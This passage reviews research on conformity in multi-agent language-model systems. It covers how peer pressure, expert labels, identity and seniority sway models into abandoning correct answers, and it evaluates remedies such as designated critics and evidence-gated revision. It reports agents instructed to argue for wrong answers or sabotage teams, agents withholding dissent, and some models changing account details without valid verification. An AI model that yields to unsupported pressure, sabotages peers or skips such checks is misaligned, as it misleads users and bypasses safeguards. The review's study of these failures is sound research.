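Larger groups of opponents also swayed o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering. The researchers tested it on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias in which the correct answer to some questions is "unknown" because they don't contain enough information. On such questions about race, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98.6% with two opponents to 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

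### Stronger opponents and longer arguments

Ko and colleagues also varied which model played the opponents. The prompt didn't name the models, so the deciding agent could respond only to the quality and style of their arguments. Qwen2.5 7B got 29.9% of MMLU-Pro questions right against three copies of itself, but 22.6% against three copies of the larger Qwen2.5 14B. Qwen2.5 14B got 31.3% right against copies of itself and 37.4% against the smaller model.

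Capability doesn't explain all of this. Qwen2.5 14B did better against GPT-4o (35.1%) than against itself, and so did Gemma 3 12B (27.9% compared with 23.1%). Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments are more persuasive when they come from the same family of models. That makes sense, since a model is probably more likely to be persuaded by the kind of argument it would write itself. Some models may also be worse at following an instruction to argue for a wrong answer, which would make them weaker opponents regardless of their expertise.

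To test the effect of length, the researchers used a single opponent and had it write arguments ranging from one sentence to three paragraphs. Length had the largest effect on BBQ questions that contain the answer, where Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points, from 81.4% to 71.9% on gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% on race. Its accuracy hardly changed on questions where "unknown" was correct. On MMLU-Pro, the longest arguments lowered this model's accuracy by 0.7 points and Qwen2.5 7B's by 1.9 points.

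The researchers compare this to the way people who talk more tend to dominate a group. But a three-paragraph argument can also include more reasons than a one-sentence argument. Hao and colleagues found that specific faulty arguments misled models more than empty ones, so the extra reasons may matter more than the extra words. Padding a one-sentence argument with repetition would test this, because it adds words without adding reasons.

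Rhetorical style mattered less. Three opponents stressed their credentials, their logic or the emotional side of the question. None of these styles hurt Qwen2.5 7B noticeably more than plain arguments did. Qwen2.5 14B lost up to 7 points on BBQ questions where "unknown" was correct, but none on questions that contained the answer. Appeals to credentials and logic also lowered its accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

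The opponents in these experiments were always wrong, so being open to better arguments could only hurt. Among honest peers, a more capable model is usually right more often, and an agent that recognised stronger arguments would normally gain from following them. There is much less reason to think a longer argument is more likely to be right.

### The word "expert"

The effect of a peer's claimed expertise is easier to isolate than the effect of its argument, because researchers can change the expert label without changing anything else. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested models on 1,989 yes/no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, with the relevant text provided. Each model then learned that another assistant had given the opposite answer, without any reasons. That assistant was either anonymous or described as a specialist in the field.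 The table shows how results in the expert version differed from those in the anonymous one, in percentage points.

| Model | Answers reversed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +5.0 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

Four of the five models reversed more answers for an expert than for an anonymous assistant, but only two clearly became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's result depended on the subject. Without the legal questions, it reversed fewer answers for the expert, and its accuracy was 3.5 points higher.

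In the most tightly controlled test, both assistants gave the same two-sentence argument, and the prompts differed only in the sentence describing the source. The expert label raised reversals by 4.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the average increase was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). The label therefore has a small but real effect, which seems weaker in newer models.

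Reversals also depended on how reliable the description made the expert seem. When the prompt added that the expert might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4's reversals fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. Adding a good track record raised reversals in all five models tested, which agrees with Batra and colleagues' finding that a stated record influences models more than status does. The word "expert" implies that the source is often right, which may be why that label had an effect here when Gong and colleagues found almost none from replacing "tool" with "teammate".

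Expert disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five models in the main experiment, by 1.9 to 16.1 points compared with their first answers, mostly because they started with more right answers than wrong ones. In the version with arguments, for example, 91.8% of GPT-4o-mini's first answers were right. After hearing from the expert, it corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers but abandoned 27.7% of its right ones, which lowered its accuracy by 19.7 points. It was 2.5 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but at that starting accuracy it had to be more than 11 times as likely to keep its accuracy from falling.

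However, an assistant that always contradicts the agent is right only when the agent is wrong, so GPT-4o-mini's "expert" was right 8% of the time, which is worse than any real expert. If a real expert were right in half of its disagreements with GPT-4o-mini, and the model revised its answers at the same two rates, its accuracy on the disputed questions would rise from 50% to 71%. Tang and Lin give good evidence that the "expert" label influences models, but the losses they measured don't show that yielding to experts is a mistake.

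### Shared identity

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave agents short descriptions of themselves and had them read the opinions of similar or dissimilar peers. In one example, the agent is a 35-year-old software engineer, the similar peer is a 34-year-old data scientist and the dissimilar peer is a 28-year-old artist. When agents heard from only one peer and that peer was wrong, they adopted its answer more often if the peer was similar. This held for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on all six benchmarks reported. The difference ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points and averaged 5. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o agents adopted the wrong answer 38.3% of the time when the peer was similar and 30.8% when the peer was dissimilar.

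The effect was usually larger when the agent could side with one of two peers who gave different wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o followed the more similar peer 21 points more often when the two peers differed most in their similarity to it, but only 4 points more often when they differed least. Favouritism was also stronger in subjects where GPT-4o did worse on its own (r = −0.70 across 57 subjects). The researchers think that agents fall back on identity when a question is hard. A simpler possibility is that an agent that knows less relies more on its peers in general, so any preference between them affects more of its answers.

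When only one peer was right, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro depended on how similar that peer was. With the largest difference in similarity between the peers, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly if the similar peer was right and 58.0% if the dissimilar peer was right. With the smallest difference, the figures were 72.9% and 71.9%.

The average of each pair is almost the same, at 72.5% and 72.4%. So if similar and dissimilar peers were right equally often, this favouritism wouldn't lower GPT-4o's overall accuracy, because the gain from listening to the data scientist would offset the loss from ignoring the artist. It would do harm in groups where similar agents tend to miss the same errors, because an agent would then discount the peer most likely to catch its mistakes.

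The researchers also hid the peers' descriptions, and favouritism fell close to zero. They take this as confirmation that identity caused the favouritism, but the single-peer test is better evidence. Without descriptions, and with the peers in random order, the agent had no way to tell which peer was similar, so favouritism could hardly have persisted except by chance.

Similarity may also be confounded with apparent expertise. The artist in the example "values creativity and intuitive understanding over technical analysis", which gives any agent, similar to her or not, a reason to doubt her on a technical question. This effect should partly average out, because the researchers used many different descriptions and an artist's similar peers would be other artists. The researchers could check for it by comparing how an engineer and an artist respond to the same two peers.

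### Past agreement

Agents can also defer more to peers that have agreed with them before. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated quiz. The model saw a record of earlier rounds, in which its peers had matched its answers anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. The peers then supported or opposed its answer to a new question. The researchers call the rate of past agreement "trust", although it doesn't measure how often the peers were right.

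The table shows how Qwen2.5 14B responded to peers with each kind of history.

| Peers' answer to the new question | Effect measured | Never agreed before | Always agreed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong answer | Right answers given up | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Implausible wrong answer | Right answers given up | 26.4% | 48.8% |
| Right answer | Wrong answers corrected | 67.1% | 72.5% |

A history of agreement from peers made the model give up 14 to 22 percentage points more of its right answers, but correct only 5 points more of its wrong ones. It also seems to have made the model less careful. The model resisted implausible answers better than plausible ones when its peers had never agreed with it, but not when they had always agreed.

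Past agreement can be a reasonable guide to a peer's accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time, a peer that has always given the same answers has also been right 70% of the time, while one that has never given the same answer has been right at most 30% of the time. But a peer that has always agreed has been no more accurate than the model and has never caught its mistakes. The most useful peer is one that was right when the model was wrong, which means it must have disagreed with the model. In this experiment, past agreement was also unrelated to whether peers were right about the new question, so giving it more weight could not help the model choose correct answers.

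### Seniority

Seniority usually combines expertise with rank. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tries to separate the two in groups of agents that write research proposals. It measures how varied the proposals are, which is only indirect evidence about deference, and it can't show whether deferring made the agents more accurate.

Groups of experts in different fields produced the least varied proposals, with a Vendi score of 4.7. Leader-led groups scored higher, and groups of first-year PhD students scored 8.1. The experts' proposals were rated slightly higher for quality (8.5 out of 10, compared with 7.9), but DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and rated them.

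In a follow-up experiment, the three agents in each group had equal rank and were either all senior researchers or all juniors. The senior groups' ideas were now slightly more varied than the junior groups', scoring 3.02 compared with 2.89 (p = 0.03). These scores are lower than the earlier ones because they measure variety within a single topic. Telling agents what to focus on, instead of letting them explore freely, made no clear difference. The paper concludes that expertise narrows a group's ideas only when it comes with a hierarchy.

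This is plausible, and would mean that agents respond more to rank than to knowledge. But the groups of experts from different fields weren't described as having a leader, and they were the least varied of all. The paper later counts them as hierarchical without explaining why.

Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. Two of its tables give a score of 3.09 for senior researchers working without a leader, compared with 2.29 for leader-led groups. A third comparison implies that the leaderless score was 1.66, which is almost exactly the score the paper reports elsewhere for GPT-5.1 groups, so this comparison may have used the wrong baseline. The text also gives 3.09 as the score for the experts from different fields, but another table lists their score as 2.20.

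The conclusion depends on which figure is right. If leaderless seniors scored 3.09, their ideas were more varied than those of both the leader-led groups and the students (2.76), which supports the idea that rank is the problem. But that score would contradict the paper's main text, which describes leaderless seniors as collapsing much like leader-led groups. If they scored 1.66, seniors produced the narrowest range of ideas even without a leader, and the conclusion fails. The follow-up experiment is better evidence, but it found a small difference.

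### Too little deference to a real expert

In most of these experiments, an agent that ignored its peers would have done well. Pappu and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which one member of the team knew more than the others. In the survival tasks, for example, one agent received the official reasons for how useful each item was. The team of four then discussed the ranking for four rounds and submitted a joint answer.

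The researchers split the team's shortfall into failure to identify the expert and failure to use the expert. Suppose the expert alone has an error of 10, and the team has an error of 16 when it isn't told who the expert is and 14 when it is. The team then loses 2 points by failing to identify the expert and another 4 by failing to use the expert even when told who it is. In the actual results, failure to use the expert was the main problem. Telling the team who the expert was helped only modestly, even though the researchers had tuned the prompt to encourage deference. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their best member once they know who it is.

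Teams also fell short on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), where the members were different models, some as capable as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The paper reports shortfalls of 8.1% to 37.6%. The "expert" here is whichever member does best on a given question, which can make the comparison unfair to the team. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time, but the team couldn't know which one to follow. The survival tasks avoid this problem because the expert's advantage is real and known in advance.

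Knowing whom to trust is evidently not enough. Chu and Huang similarly found that when a single model dealt with a partner, giving it the exact probabilities that described the partner fixed some of its errors but introduced others.

Agents appear to give a source somewhat more weight when it is labeled an expert, but not nearly as much as a real expert deserves. This would reconcile these teams' behavior with the experiments in which an expert label won more deference. The label in those experiments moved answers by only a few percentage points, which is too much when the "expert" is wrong nine times out of ten and far too little when it has the official answers.

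The habit of compromising that Pappu and colleagues observed probably explains much of the teams' shortfall. If the expert ranks an item first and three others rank it ninth, the average is seventh. With seven others ranking it ninth, the average is eighth, because the expert has only an eighth of the weight. Larger teams did do worse, with results closer to those of their average member. But compromise also diluted the opinion of a member instructed to sabotage the team, so teams with a saboteur lost very little.

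## What makes agents criticise each other more usefully?

Judging a remedy for excessive deference requires measuring both the share of errors that agents catch and the share of sound work that they object to, because an agent that objects more often isn't necessarily a better critic. Suppose a team produces 100 proposals, 20 of them flawed. One critic objects to 12 of the flawed proposals and 8 of the sound ones, while another objects to 18 of the flawed proposals and 60 of the sound ones. The second critic catches six more flaws, but 77% of its objections are wrong, compared with 40% of the first critic's.

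The debate procedure *RedDebate* (2025) includes an extreme critic, a "devil" agent instructed to reject its targets' answers whether or not they are correct, and to keep doing so even if the answers improve. An agent that follows this prompt objects to every answer, so its peers can't tell from the objection alone whether an answer is wrong. Its reasons might still be useful, but only if another agent checks them.

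### Agreeable and disagreeable agents

Yao and colleagues used prompts to set how agreeable each debater was, on a scale from 1 to 8. A level 1 "troublemaker" reasons independently and is willing to disagree, while a level 8 "peacemaker" puts harmony ahead of accuracy. They tested every combination of levels with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and measured accuracy and the disagreement collapse rate.

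The worst combinations usually consisted of very agreeable debaters. Most of the best combinations included both peacemakers and troublemakers, so the researchers recommend mixing the two. However, when a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent on CommonsenseQA, accuracy was highest with two troublemakers.

The gains were also small. Across 45 combinations, two Qwen agents scored between 81.98% and 83.87% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 83.62% when the prompts didn't mention agreeableness. The best combination answered about three more questions correctly out of roughly 1,200, and the best of 45 results will usually beat the baseline slightly by chance. For the mixed pair, the best combination scored 82.06%, about one point above its baseline. A single Qwen agent scored 85.50%, higher than either pair's best combination, so debate was not worthwhile for either pair.

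Adding a judge helped more, raising accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 83.6% to 86.7% for the two Qwen agents and from 81.0% to 86.5% for the mixed pair. Some of this gain may come from the judge breaking ties, because two debaters who still disagree have no majority. The judge's own agreeableness made little difference.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested a wider range of tones in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*. Four GPT-4.1 agents played community leaders choosing one of three places to shelter from a disaster. They all knew the same nine facts, and each knew one more that the others didn't. They talked for 15 rounds under one of five instructions, ranging from aiming for consensus to treating the conversation as a battleground.

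The share of agents that chose the right place rose from 17.8% with the most cooperative instruction to 33.9% with the most hostile one. But the share of groups in which most agents chose it peaked at 20% with a moderately cooperative instruction and fell to zero with the most hostile one. Li and colleagues conclude that contradiction improves individual judgement but stops groups from converging.

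There is good evidence that hostility prevented convergence, but only weak evidence that it improved judgement. With three options, agents choosing at random would be right 33.3% of the time, almost exactly the hostile agents' score. The cooperative agents did worse than chance because the shared facts favoured a wrong answer, and hostility may only have spread the agents' choices across the options. If four agents chose independently at random, at least three would be right in 11% of groups. This never happened in the hostile groups, which suggests that the agents were avoiding each other's choices, as their instructions encouraged.

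*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) examined whether disagreeable agents do better work. One prompt described every agent in a team with phrases such as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". In coding discussions, disagreement rose from at most 2% of what the agents did in their messages to 45–51% for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Grok-3, and from 3% to 10% for DeepSeek V3.1. A milder prompt described agents as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. The table shows the average number of milestones that teams reached on coding and research tasks, as scored by a language model.

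| Model | Task | No personality | Disagreeable | Milder prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Coding | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | Research | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | Coding | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Grok-3 | Research | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Coding | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Research | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Coding | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Research | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

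Keluskar and colleagues argue that hostility largely spares coding tasks because code has to follow formal rules however rudely the agents discuss it. This fits the results for GPT-4o, which lost 14% of its coding milestones and 66% of its research milestones. It fits Grok-3 much less well, with losses of 23% and 30%. In coding, only Grok-3's loss was statistically significant, but the experiment used five tasks, so it could easily have missed real losses in the other models.

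The amount of disagreement doesn't explain the results either. With the milder prompt, Grok-3 agents voiced almost no disagreement in coding discussions, yet they reached fewer milestones than agents without a personality. When told to be disagreeable, Claude agents disagreed as much as any other agents, but this had almost no effect on their scores.

In a pilot experiment, the researchers made only one member of a team disagreeable. Ordinary teams had better published averages in all six comparisons, although the researchers report that a team with a disagreeable leader can match or slightly exceed an ordinary one. Among GPT-4o teams doing research, for example, ordinary teams averaged 10.5 milestones, compared with 9.7 for teams with a disagreeable leader and 4.2 for teams with a disagreeable agent in second position. A disagreeable leader did lower performance less than a whole team of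 disagreeable agents.

### Asking agents not to withhold dissent

Agents can raise more objections without being hostile if they simply say what they would say in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model of when this helps a group that starts out mostly wrong. It uses three rates:

- The withholding rate, c, is the probability that an agent states the majority's answer when its own private answer is different.
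- The internalisation rate, a, is the probability that an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- The net correction rate, γ, measures how much more often agents move to the right answer than away from it when they reconsider after seeing dissent.

The net correction rate is γ = ρ(2r − 1), where ρ is the probability that an agent reconsiders when everyone it can see disagrees with it, and r is the probability that it then reaches the right answer. When only a few agents are right, each round of discussion multiplies their number by about 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ. The correct minority grows if this is greater than 1, which requires

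c < γ / (γ + a).

For example, if ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, then γ = 0.6 and the threshold is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. The correct minority will disappear if agents withhold their dissent more than 55% of the time. If reconsidering is no better than tossing a coin (r = 0.5), the threshold is zero, and the correct minority will disappear however openly agents dissent.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on tasks where the agents held different facts. When told to answer honestly rather than to value cohesion, agents withheld less dissent and their groups gained more from discussion. Rewarding correctness didn't make harmful flips rarer in the debates run by Wynn and colleagues, so asking for honesty may work better.

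Models that reason before answering voiced dissent more often, but this honesty wasn't enough. They also tended to adopt the majority's answer privately, which lowered their threshold, and they mostly shared evidence for their own answers, so their groups often lacked the facts needed to find the right answer. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion.

The researchers also forced agents from four models to either always or never withhold their dissent. Always withholding it nearly eliminated the gain from discussion, but never withholding it increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already agreed, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal.

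The withholding rate counts any agent that privately disagreed with the majority before a round and publicly agrees during it, so it wrongly includes agents that have changed their minds. Telling those agents to speak up can't help, because they no longer disagree.

### A designated critic

Developers can also make one agent the critic. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) did this in five runs of an automated research system. In each run, a research agent (GPT-6.1 Sol) wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions and sent its five favourites, without its scores, to a critic (GPT-6 Astra). The research agent then chose a question, did the study and wrote a paper.

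The critic raised 119 points, 21 to 26 per run, and the research agent fully or partly adopted 89 of them. Yet the critique never changed which question the agent chose, partly because the agent was not allowed to use the critic's rankings as a reason to choose or reject a question. The agent could still change its scores in response to specific points.

The critique did change how the agent studied the question it chose. In a study of Swiss crops, for example, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method on the same computer-classified map, so errors in the map would have affected both steps. After the critique, it used farmers' declarations instead. In a study of weather forecasts, the critic pointed out that one result the agent expected to find was true by mathematics alone, and the agent accepted this.

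The number of points is a poor measure of how useful the critic was. Only 35 of the 119 concerned the question the agent eventually chose, so most were about studies that never took place. Adoption doesn't show that a point was right, because the research agent decided what to adopt, and a deferential agent would adopt bad advice too. Fujimura planted no errors and didn't compare papers written with and without the critique. The experiment therefore doesn't measure what share of errors the critic caught or how much sound work it attacked.

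Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed each paper, re-running the study from its records. The reviewer made 40 findings across the five papers, and the research agent fully or partly adopted all of them. In the crop study, the reviewer found that the farmers' declarations now served as both the ground truth and the labels used to audit that truth, so adopting the critic's point hadn't fully removed the circularity.

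In another paper, the reviewer noticed that scrambled data produced changes as large as the real data did. The agent withdrew its main claim and wrote that the effect "was not established". In a count of critiques, this finding has the same weight as each of the 14 that the reviewer rated minor.

Access to the records probably made the reviewer's criticism more useful, because the reviewer could use them to test the claims. Reviewers can also do harm. Ann and colleagues found that the first round of criticism worsened most solutions to two optimisation problems.

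### Independent work first

Asking agents to write alone before any discussion seems a natural way to preserve disagreement, because they can't defer to a draft they haven't read. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* recommends this. It tested the nominal group technique, developed for human groups, in which members write down their ideas separately before discussing them. Groups of agents that used it started with more varied ideas than groups that began with a discussion.

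In a controlled experiment in the same paper, however, the final proposals were not more varied. Three DeepSeek-V3 agents wrote research proposals either through ordinary discussion or after blind first drafts, and the prompts described the agents as either senior researchers or first-year PhD students. The table shows the average Vendi score within a topic.

| Agents | Ordinary discussion | Blind first drafts |
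|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | 3.125 | 2.669 |
| First-year PhD students | 2.236 | 2.196 |

The procedure with blind drafts lowered variety on all 20 topics among senior researchers, but the difference among students was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.30).

This doesn't show that the drafts reduced variety, because the procedures also differed in who spoke when. After the blind drafts, for instance, the leader stayed out of the next two rounds. The score also compares final proposals from different sessions, so it doesn't measure disagreement within a session. Three agents could argue more after drafting alone and still reach a similar compromise every time. Agents that draft alone may also all start from the model's most typical idea, when a conversation might have led them elsewhere.

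Using different models in one group looks more promising. When DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked together as students, their proposals scored 3.40, compared with 2.75 for groups of DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were more varied on 19 of the 20 topics. A smaller experiment with the same three models found no gain for students. But it compared 25 mixed-group sessions per topic with 50 from DeepSeek-V3, which probably put the mixed groups at a disadvantage because a larger set of proposals can contain more distinct ideas. None of these experiments shows whether agents caught more of each other's errors.

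Private votes succeeded in the experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, which suggests that independent work may be most useful when the group keeps the agents' separate judgements instead of discussing them until the agents agree.

### Requiring evidence before changing an answer

The remedies so far are meant to produce more dissent. Another approach is to change what agents accept as a reason to revise their answers. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users who argued for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong. The experiment therefore measures how often a model gives in to a mistaken user and how often it accepts a valid correction.

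The researchers told models to treat insistence, claimed expertise or the agreement of others as a reason to re-check an answer, but not as a reason to change it. Models could change an answer only if re-checking supported the change or the user gave an argument or fact that held up on its own. The researchers call this evidence-gated revision.

When users claimed authority, the instruction made Llama 3.3 70B give in to mistaken users less often (11% of the time, down from 97%), but it also made the model accept valid corrections less often (38%, down from 99%). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction is an improvement for Llama only when fewer than about 59% of users' challenges are correct (0.86 / (0.86 + 0.61)).

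Llama got better at telling good challenges from bad ones. Its d′, which measures this ability, rose by about 1.0 when users cited a source, although its starting value was unreliable because it had given in to almost everyone. The other two models didn't improve. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to change its answers whether the user was right or wrong, and when users simply disagreed, it became slightly worse at telling good challenges from bad ones. Ministral 3B gave in about as often as before. Models also differed widely without the instruction. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro had a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8, compared with less than 0.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models.

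The instruction may have had so little effect partly because the users gave the model nothing to check. They only asserted an answer or named a textbook that the model couldn't open. A model told to rely on evidence could only work through the problem again, and it had already made its own errors consistently.

Models did much better when evidence was available. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Each model faced the same kinds of pressure in 960 conversations. Five of the seven models never changed the address without valid verification, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned its correct answers in 96–100% of conversations in the first experiment.

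These results look somewhat better than they otherwise would, because Basta and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a model had followed the policy without pressure. Still, giving models a trustworthy signal from outside the conversation, with a clear rule for using it, seems to work far better than general advice to demand evidence.

All of this concerns users, so applying it to peers is an inference. In the nearest test with peers, by Qu and colleagues, asking small models to reflect before giving a final answer reduced both harmful and beneficial changes. Asking them to reason step by step reduced harmful changes only when every peer was wrong. But those simulated peers also gave answers without supporting evidence. A real peer can often attach a test result or a link to the relevant file, which might make evidence-gated revision more selective. Testing this would require peers that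 are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with and without evidence that the agent can check.

### Suspicion and trust

Making agents more suspicious of everyone can lead them to ignore the one peer that is right. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) measured how much such a peer can help. When three agents argued for a wrong answer in messages presented as coming from the user, the tested model adopted it about 76% of the time. When one of the three argued for the right answer instead, the figure fell to about 5%. A dissenter that stated the right answer without arguing for it had 80–90% of this effect. Even when three agents opposed the dissenter, the model adopted the wrong answer only 21% of the time.

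A dissenter can protect a group in this way only if its peers are willing to be influenced. An agent told to distrust all its peers will discount the dissenter as well as the majority. In the model by Mansuri and colleagues, if general suspicion halves both the rate at which agents internalise the majority's answer (a) and the rate at which dissent corrects them (γ), then in the earlier example a falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and γ from 0.6 to 0.3. The threshold is then 0.3 / 0.55, still about 0.55, so the group can tolerate no more withheld dissent than before.

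An agent that generally trusts its peers will readily accept a dissenter's correction, but it will also accept a confident error and pass it on. Each peer that repeats the error makes it look better supported.

The threshold improves when agents get better at judging which answer is right. If reconsidering led to the right answer 90% of the time instead of 80%, γ would rise to 0.8 and the threshold to 0.62. A dissenter can help its peers judge by attaching a failing test to its objection, since they can run the test whether or not they trust the dissenter.
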